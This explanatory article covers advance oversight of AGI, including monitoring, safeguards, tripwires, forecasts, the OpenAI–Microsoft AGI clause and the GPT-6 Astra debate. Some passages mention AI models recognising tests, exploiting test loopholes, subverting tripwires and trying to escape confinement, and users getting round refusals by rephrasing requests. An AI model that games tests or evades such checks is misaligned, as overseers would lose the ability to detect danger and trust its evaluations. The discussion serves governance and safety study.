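# Monitoring and safeguards for artificial general intelligence: oversight designed before AGI exists

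## What AGI means and what it takes to oversee it in advance

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence at least as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, such as writing, programming, planning and research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers, have each made building it a stated goal. The definition leaves a good deal open. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, worked with nearly the same wording and conceded that it is vague, and rival definitions differ over which people, which tasks and how much autonomy should count. Superintelligence is a further step: AI far more capable than people in nearly every domain. (Since September 2026 US agencies have also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI of any kind, which is a separate matter.)

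Overseeing AGI in advance means deciding, before such a system exists or before anyone agrees that it does, how to detect dangerous capabilities and respond to them. The main reason to start early is that laws, tests and security measures can take years to put in place, while a developer can train a new model in months.

### From chips to users

What an overseer can observe or control depends on how developers build a model. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, begins as a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, divides the work that follows into stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network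 huge amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Developers then refine the resulting base model, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises those they do not. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Finally, engineers connect the model to software that gives it memory, a web browser or control of a computer. These tools turn the model into an agent that can pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision.

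An overseer can step in at five points along this route. The earliest is hardware. Large training runs need chips in quantities that are hard to hide, so a government can in principle track who owns them. Bengio and colleagues report two developments that weaken this form of oversight. Developers can increasingly spread training across several data centres, and they can cheaply reproduce much of an expensive model's ability through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one.

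Before a training run starts, a developer can report how much computation it will use. This amount has become a poorer guide to a model's ability, because gains increasingly come from work done after pretraining and from letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) concludes that rules tied to training scale alone are likely to be incomplete.

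The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before the public hears of it. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know especially little about this stage. Release is the developer's last chance to withhold the model entirely. Releasing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, is permanent because nobody can recall the copies. Users can also strip out its protections more easily. The final stage is use, when a company that runs a model on its own servers can log requests, filter answers and close accounts. It can do none of this for a downloaded copy on someone else's machine.

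People discussing oversight often confuse evaluation, monitoring and safeguards. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Monitoring is continuing observation of a model, its users, its developer or the chips it runs on. A safeguard lowers the risk once a capability exists, such as by training the model to refuse certain requests, restricting access or protecting the weights from theft. Suppose evaluators find that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The finding protects nobody until someone adds a safeguard, and the safeguard will sometimes fail because users can extract harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Monitoring would let the developer detect these attempts.

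### False alarms and misses

Advance oversight depends on a trigger, an observation that sets off a response chosen beforehand. A trigger can produce a false alarm, firing when there is no danger, or a miss, failing to fire when there is. A false alarm may delay a useful medicine or write an ineffective precaution into law. A miss leaves people exposed to the harm the response was meant to prevent.

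The amount of evidence needed to justify acting on a possible danger depends on how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a miss. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *F* from acting and *p* × *M* from waiting, so acting is better whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a miss would be nineteen times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 5%. Requiring 95% certainty implies the reverse, that a false alarm would be nineteen times as harmful as a miss. Nobody can reliably estimate *F* and *M* for AGI, but the formula shows that the threshold depends on the response being considered. Weak evidence can justify a few more weeks of testing, which would do little harm if the alarm were false, but a ban on further training needs much stronger evidence.

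The formula leaves out time, and accounting for it weakens the case for waiting. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects is slow to gather, so policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A policymaker who waits for certainty will raise hardly any false alarms but will miss every danger that arrives before the evidence is conclusive. They will also miss any danger that arrives before the response is ready, which is why some developers set a warning threshold below the level they fear.

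Better testing helps less than one might hope, because tests can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. Models often do better on tests than in real work, which causes false alarms. They have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until after release. In 2025, several developers' tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers released the models with additional safeguards, accepting that these might prove unnecessary, to reduce the chance of missing a real danger.

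### How far away AGI might be

Forecasters cannot date AGI to within a year or two, which would let governments schedule their preparations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a sense of how far they are from that precision. In April and May, the institute asked a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters about a demanding version of AGI, a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the superforecasters as people with a proven forecasting record, most of whom ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a US intelligence forecasting tournament.

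The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Without assuming that the panel will agree, an expert who held all the median views would put the chance of AGI at about 20% by 2039 and about 40% by 2050 (half of 80%).

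Company leaders name much earlier dates. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years, down from three to five, according to Hunt's October report, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company could build an internal AGI-level system by the end of 2026, according to ZN.UA's Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ*.

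Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. A system that existed only inside OpenAI could count as AGI for Altman but not for the panel, whose definition requires commercial availability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) show how much the wording of a question can change the answer. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. But Sarma and colleagues also find that people who use the same definitions and look at the same data still disagree substantially.

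It is hard to say whom to believe. Company leaders see unreleased models that few outsiders see, but they also have investors to impress. The panel may be too slow to adjust. The institute asked its members to forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Experts and superforecasters gave medians of about three and a half hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes.

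The forecast dates also keep changing. The 2047 median from the researchers' survey was 13 years earlier than the figure from a survey a year before. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters and shows that only one of them moved their date earlier during 2025, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to prepare for a range of futures and to reassess when they observe particular events, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own.

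### Tripwires, fire alarms and an early survey

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described preset triggers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, before the models they now apply to existed. He called them tripwires, and they shut a project down if its AI crosses a preset limit. He wanted such controls in place before an AI became superintelligent, because afterwards people might be unable to impose any. John Danaher's summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, describes Bostrom's three kinds of tripwire. Behavioural tripwires use detectors around a confined AI to catch attempts to reach the outside world, for instance by radio. Ability tripwires are regular tests that end the project if the AI shows new skills, improves unusually fast or nears a set level. Content tripwires monitor the AI's internal processing for suspicious changes, such as a shift in how it represents its goals.

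Bostrom saw that an advanced AI might subvert a tripwire in an unforeseen way, and that developers might lose patience with alarms that kept interrupting their work. The worry about subversion looks better founded now. In Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 13*, a tripwire involves testing the system without its knowledge, and a model that can recognise a test undermines that condition. Grace also observed that tripwires mostly buy time, because they don't provide a safe way to use a powerful system, and a less careful project may overtake the one that stopped. Policy writers later adopted the term. In research from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a tripwire is a level of capability that calls for safeguards promised beforehand.

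A tripwire is useless unless people act when it goes off. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave reasons to doubt that they would. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill out a questionnaire as the room filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three did not react. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argued that people hold back for fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave the building without embarrassment.

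He argued that there will be signs of AGI approaching, but no clear warning that everyone recognises. Whenever AI masters a task, observers can conclude that the task was easier than they had thought, as happened with chess after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Even leading figures in a field can badly misjudge how close a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped to achieve it. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one.

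Two well-chosen anecdotes cannot show how often experts err like this, and Yudkowsky granted that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. His social argument has held up better. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an undated explainer, says AI has achieved several feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including chess, Go and the Turing test, without most people taking them as such. It gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, but the forecasts made in 2026 still differ by decades.

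One reader's reply to Yudkowsky's essay suggests that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, so even a somewhat arbitrary milestone might work as an alarm for AGI if people had trained beforehand to respond to it. Rules written in advance are meant to provide that kind of practice. They let people decide whether a particular model has crossed a particular line without having to settle whether AGI is near.

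By 2023 specialists largely agreed on what companies trying to build AGI should do. Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 92 people from AI companies, academia and civil society to take a survey between 26 April and 8 May of that year, and 51 replied. Respondents rated 50 statements about such practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A majority agreed with 49 of them, and the average rating was 1.39. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessments before deployment, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Support was weaker for notifying other companies, which averaged 0.4. Avoiding sudden jumps in capability drew the most disagreement, at 16.2%.

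These figures overstate the consensus. Schuett and colleagues chose respondents for their expertise and availability rather than at random, and drew some of the statements from what companies already did or planned to do. Respondents from the companies agreed more strongly on average (1.54) than academics did (1.16). People who agree that a company should test for dangerous capabilities may still disagree about which capabilities matter, at what level, and what the company must do if it finds them.

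### Five questions for every case

A rule written in advance has to specify those details, whether it is a contract, a statute, a company policy or an international agreement. The same five questions therefore apply to each of the cases that follow.

1. What triggers action? The trigger might be an amount of computation, a test result, an incident or somebody's declaration that AGI has arrived, and each brings its own mix of false alarms and misses.
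2. Who measures it? Developers know their models best and have the most to lose from a bad result. Outsiders are freer to report one, but they usually need the developer's permission to look.
3. What must follow? The answer can be anything from a notice to a regulator to a halt in training, and a costly response calls for stronger evidence.
4. Who can enforce it? A company can rewrite a promise it made only to itself. A court or regulator can compel a company, though usually only within one country's reach.
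5. What happens if the forecast is wrong? Xavier proposes, without having tested the idea in practice, that rules should remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates sharply. A plan that assumes AGI in 2050 fails if Hassabis is right, and one that imposes heavy costs in expectation of AGI in 2028 may have lost its political support by the time AGI comes.

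## The OpenAI–Microsoft contract that depended on AGI

From 2019 until April 2026, a commercial agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI included terms that depended on whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft had paid for access to OpenAI's technology, but OpenAI could withhold that technology once it amounted to AGI. The clause divided up property and money and required no safety tests or pause, so it is an imperfect example of oversight. But it was a binding rule triggered by AGI, and the two companies ran into most of the problems a regulator would face in writing one.

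### From a charter to a licence

The definition came from the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company first published in April 2018. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is clear enough for a mission statement, but anyone using it as a test would have to decide which humans count, whether "work" includes nursing and plumbing, and whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a 2026 commentary, adds that it may be impossible to tell whether a system outperforms people at their jobs until employers have deployed it, and that legal or ethical objections may slow deployment.

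In a lesser-known clause of the Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise would at least take effect before AGI existed, when precautions are most useful. But it depends on OpenAI's own forecast and its opinion of the rival's values, and the Charter gives outsiders no way to enforce it.

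Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would cover its computing costs by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

Brockman's announcement described AGI differently from the Charter, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one person. A model could fit that description and still need constant supervision, which would disqualify it under the Charter. The contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in the trial of a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, another co-founder. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page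 contract used the Charter's wording almost exactly.

According to VentureBeat, OpenAI said in 2023 that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when it had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would then not cover any such system.

A board is useful as a trigger because it can weigh evidence nobody foresaw when the contract was drafted. OpenAI's board also had a stated duty to humanity rather than to shareholders. But its members would have been ruling on a question with large financial consequences for the organisation they ran. An early declaration would have let OpenAI keep its best model for itself, while a delay would have prolonged Microsoft's access. OpenAI also relied on Microsoft's money and data centres, which gave the board a reason to delay even if it believed AGI had been reached. The conflict of interest could therefore have led the board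 to declare AGI before it existed or to fail to declare it once it did.

The board's power to declare AGI was useful even if the board never exercised it. According to Fortune (2025), observers saw it as leverage OpenAI could use to change or end Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration.

### A hundred billion dollars in profit

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had adopted a financial test for AGI the year before. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, reproduces the passage. OpenAI would reach AGI "only when" it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, that total was about $100 billion.

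Accounts of the report differ on the role of the profit figure. *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of 'AGI'* (2024) treats it as the whole definition, so any system that made enough profit would be AGI. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* treats it as an addition to the older test, which requires a system to outperform people at most commercially valuable work. The words "only when" favour The Decoder's reading. If that is right, AGI could not be declared until the profit test was met, and meeting it would not be enough on its own.

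Either version protected Microsoft. OpenAI's board could no longer end the licence simply because a model impressed it, and Microsoft could expect the technology to be capable of generating its full return before access ended. The Decoder also cites a source who told The Information that Microsoft would get whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. It is less clear what OpenAI received in exchange, though it needed a great deal of capital and Microsoft was supplying it.

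The main problem with using profit as a trigger is that it does not track danger. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous whether or not subscriptions cover its costs. A company might also keep its most capable model for internal use, where it earns nothing directly. Profit does have the advantage that accountants can audit it, but the wording weakens this, because the *ability* to generate $100 billion is a forecast of future earnings.

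The profit test would also have been poorly timed. When the report appeared, OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If it had then earned $20 billion a year, it would have reached the total at the end of 2033, four or five years after the date by which Hassabis now expects AGI. If profit alone was enough, the test could also have produced a false alarm, because higher prices or cheaper chips could push a company past the total without any change in what its models could do.

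### The expert panel

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to reorganise as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and it needed Microsoft's consent. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* puts the possible cost of missing the year-end deadline at $10 billion. Microsoft was in a strong position to bargain, and the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October reflected this. OpenAI would still decide when to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would hold roughly 27% of the new company, a stake worth about $135 billion, and would keep its licence to OpenAI's models even after AGI.

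Several other rights and payments still depended on AGI. The table sets them beside the terms that replaced them six months later.

| Right or payment | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Exclusive access for software developers through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Until AGI | Ended; OpenAI may use any cloud |
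| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer period | Through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technical progress |
| Computing limits on models Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology to reach AGI | Until a declaration of AGI | Not mentioned in the announcement |

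The payments to Microsoft gave OpenAI its clearest reason to declare AGI early. Reuters puts them at about 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft stood to lose that income, although as a shareholder it would have recovered some of the loss on paper. By early 2026 OpenAI may have had another incentive. Reuters cites a report that part of Amazon's contribution to a $110 billion funding round could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI.

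The two chief executives talked about AGI in ways that fitted these interests. Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people had barely noticed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had already dismissed companies' claims to have reached AGI as "benchmark hacking" and proposed 10% growth in the world economy as the test instead. Both men may have meant what they said, but the term is so vague that their financial interests could still have shaped their opinions.

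The best argument for having a panel is that OpenAI could no longer trigger the contract's AGI terms alone. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* welcomed the panel for this reason, and it was a real improvement. Altman's podcast remark, for instance, did not stop the payments. A panel could reject a premature claim, and the prospect of rejection would also have encouraged OpenAI to gather evidence before making one.

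The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* pointed out that the companies had published no definition, no criteria and no list of panel members. The public record therefore doesn't support TechRadar's suggestion that the deal had turned AGI into a formal, technical milestone. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella had no common definition or timeline, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Outsiders could not judge whether the panel members were independent of the two companies, predict how they would rule on a given model, or check a verdict against a published standard.

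Even if all of this had been published, the panel could only have verified declarations that OpenAI chose to make under the announced terms. If OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it, the panel would have had nothing to rule on. The panel guarded only against premature declarations, which suited Microsoft because it had the most to fear from one. A panel meant to protect the public would need the power to open an inquiry itself.

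### The end of the clause

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, and Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the accompanying cloud deal, according to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). The same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that their partnership was unchanged, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it. They did not publish the definition, so readers could not tell whether the $100 billion test still applied. The contract later shown at the Musk trial doesn't answer this question, because it is the 2019 version.

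Two months later the AGI clause was gone. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the clause had ended. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, read them the same way and added that the panel was gone too and that OpenAI might never have to announce AGI.

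Both companies gained from removing the trigger. Microsoft's income no longer depended on a declaration it couldn't control. OpenAI got a cap on what it owed, though the amount is unspecified (*OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*). It could also now sell through Microsoft's competitors as it reportedly prepared to go public. Reuters reports that Altman had already told CNBC that because AGI was a "near-term thing", OpenAI was no longer making deals that would stop when it arrived. In September 2026, Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" and dismissed a question about a formal declaration by noting that no contractual trigger depended on the term any more (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

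OpenAI never formally declared that it had achieved AGI while the clause was in force, so it is unknown how a panel or a court would have handled a declaration. The Musk trial offers only a hint. AGI was central to the mission that Musk accused OpenAI of betraying, but The Information reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred both sides from discussing AGI's risks in detail because the jury was deciding whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

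### Better triggers in insurance and medicine

Other industries have learned to avoid contracts like this one. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pay investors for taking on the risk of rare disasters. Early bonds had opaque terms, and a 2008 hurricane led to a five-year legal fight over what one bond covered. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, in biotechnology mergers, a buyer may owe the seller more if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug by a certain date.

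Wind speed works as a contract trigger because outsiders can measure it and stronger winds do more damage. Outsiders could measure the $100 billion figure only imperfectly, and it did not track how close a system was to AGI. FDA approval is a more encouraging precedent because it rests on expert judgement rather than a single measurement. Companies will stake large sums on that judgement because the agency works to public standards and has no financial stake in the merger. A regulator could set up an expert panel with the same public standards and independence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the panel would still need a better definition of AGI than the Charter's.

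The consequences of declaring AGI matter as much as its definition. A single finding that AGI had been reached would have stopped payments worth a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. Yet in a March 2025 post quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI wrote that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, but as one step in a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is that gradual, an all-or-nothing rule requires someone to draw a line between two nearly identical models, and gives each side a strong financial reason to dispute it. Regulators can attach smaller duties to narrower findings, such as requiring tighter security once a model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. This would lower the stakes of each finding, so they could act on weaker evidence.

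They should also consider who can remove the trigger. The Charter commits OpenAI to avoiding uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and the original clause served that aim by keeping AGI out of Microsoft's licence. The two companies traded this protection away in private negotiations, during the same months that Altman was calling AGI a near-term prospect. Legislators can also weaken a statute under pressure, but they generally have to do it publicly.

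## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and the tests of it

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the AGI clause was dropped from its contract with Microsoft. Within days, OpenAI's president and the head of one of its major partners both suggested that AGI had arrived. Under the old terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to an expert panel. By then, no contract or regulator required anyone to decide whether the model was AGI, so people argued about it in interviews and on social media. The episode still shows what evidence such a panel would have had and how close it could have come to a decision.

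### The launch and the replies

At a briefing on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He emphasized Astra's ability to use a computer to fill out forms and work through spreadsheets, often faster than a person. In an interview with the newsletter Stratechery he was more direct: "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Huang has a financial interest in the claim, because Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and profits from demand for AI.

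On a podcast at around the same time, Sam Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". Less than a year earlier, he had said "we built AGI" on another podcast. A rule that relied on the company's own announcement would have been hard to apply, because its president and its chief executive took different positions.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association that publishes a journal on the subject, pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had said what definition or test he had in mind. Critics had to use their own definitions, and they reached different conclusions. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, thought the claim was false. He told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such examples would refute a claim that Astra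 matches *all* human abilities, but not a claim about *most* cognitive tasks, which is the more common definition.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, also did not think Astra was AGI, but she argued that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it against. The OpenAI Charter's reference to "economically valuable work" contains a value judgement, because wages, regulation and social priorities determine which work is valuable. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", which she thought no easier to measure. If Walsh is right, a panel could have examined Astra and rejected the claim, whereas if Johnson is right, the panel would have needed a better question before it could reach a verdict.

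Researchers who have used the term for years disagree just as much. Some told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that AGI had arrived before Astra, and others that Astra fell short of it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, believes AGI arrived with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford made this case in a 2023 essay. Ben Goertzel, who worked on AGI before companies adopted the term, had been using Astra and found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself. He thought it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected to how much data and computation today's models need. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and learn better from far less reading.

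### How the yardsticks work

The best-known scale is Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023. It grades systems on two separate dimensions. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and a general system must cope with a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance compares the system with people, in five steps:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
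- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Virtuoso: at least as good as the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

Generality and performance are separate measures that are often confused. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the earliest large language models were general but not very good. Morris and colleagues classed the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) notes that the next level, "Competent AGI", matches what most people have meant by AGI. Someone who says that AGI has arrived may therefore be right about "Emerging AGI" but wrong about "Competent AGI". Morris and colleagues did not supply a set of tasks for measuring the levels, so a regulator would have to choose one.

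Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors tried to fill this gap in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their list of abilities on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from the results of many kinds of mental test. The list has ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each contributes up to 10 points to a total out of 100.

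By this measure GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, because it could not keep learning from experience. The breakdown is more informative than the total, because a model could score 90% and still forget everything it had learned as soon as a session ended, which would make it a poor substitute for an employee. The underlying psychology also doesn't require weighting the abilities equally.

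François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it has not met before, and he rejects measuring it by adding up what the system can already do. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, applies this definition to unfamiliar interactive environments. The system gets no written instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and how the environment behaves, and plan its moves. At the launch, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3*.

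Six months later, Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the test (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). The lower score came from the standard setup, which treats every company's model alike and so makes models easier to compare with one another. The higher score came from an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The adapter arguably makes the comparison with people fairer, since people taking the test can remember what they were thinking a minute ago. A rule with a 90% threshold would have taken effect only with the adapter.

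The gap persisted in the next version. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, according to his "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" (November 2026).

Brockman announced on the day of Astra's release that the benchmark was "saturated", meaning that models had reached the top of its scale. ARC Prize considered Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but said it was not claiming the model was AGI, and warned that even a perfect score would not prove that. Walsh said the test measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of what people can do, and he doubted that any single test could establish generality.

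The remaining approach is to compare models with professionals. Results vary much more on work-like tests than on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench (automating workplace tasks). Astra still failed more than a quarter of the time on computer use, which Brockman had singled out as the most important ability.

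In a test closer to real employment, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and had people grade the results against the standard it expects of its staff. None met that standard on any task, Epoch reported in "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

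One small research organisation isn't representative of the whole economy, and its staff are probably harder to match than the average office worker. Still, Epoch tested a later version of Astra than the one Brockman and Huang were discussing. The 17-point difference between two models with similar benchmark scores also shows that a threshold based on a benchmark index can miss differences that an employer would notice at once.

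### What the AGI Society found

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence over about the previous 75 years. The first is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. In the Coffee Test, a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and in the Employment Test, a machine must do the jobs that people are paid to do. More recently, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, with success at eight counting as strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited their proposal in his reply to Huang.

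The society found evidence for Astra on several of the proposed components of general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested the model on others. Even for the imitation game, the evidence came from earlier GPT models. The society concluded more broadly that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. The evidence supports this conclusion but not the stronger claim that Astra is not AGI, because the model has neither passed nor failed tests it has not been given.

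The comparison also raised the question of which system a claim is about. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. By OpenAI's account, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. Other mathematicians had not yet examined it when the society wrote. The society observed that several systems together may be able to do what none of them can do alone. The case matters for oversight because the public could not use the stronger model, so a panel asked to rule only on released products would not have examined it.

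### One model, four definitions

The definition of AGI determines whether Astra qualifies, but Brockman and Huang did not settle on one. The table applies four definitions to Astra, and each verdict depends on a premise that informed people dispute.

| Definition of AGI | Verdict on Astra | Main evidence | Premise that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can attempt an open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes | Language models could already do this in 2023 | Generality requires no minimum level of skill |
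| It learns better than people do, from far less material (Bach) | No | Today's models train on vast amounts of text | How a system acquired its abilities matters, as well as what it can do |
| It matches a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains (Hendrycks and co-authors) | Undecided | The paper's scores stop at GPT-5, which had no lasting memory | Notes stored outside the model do not count as memory |
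| It outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI Charter) | Undecided, leaning no | A later version fell short of Epoch AI's staff standard | The tasks tested are representative of most paid work |

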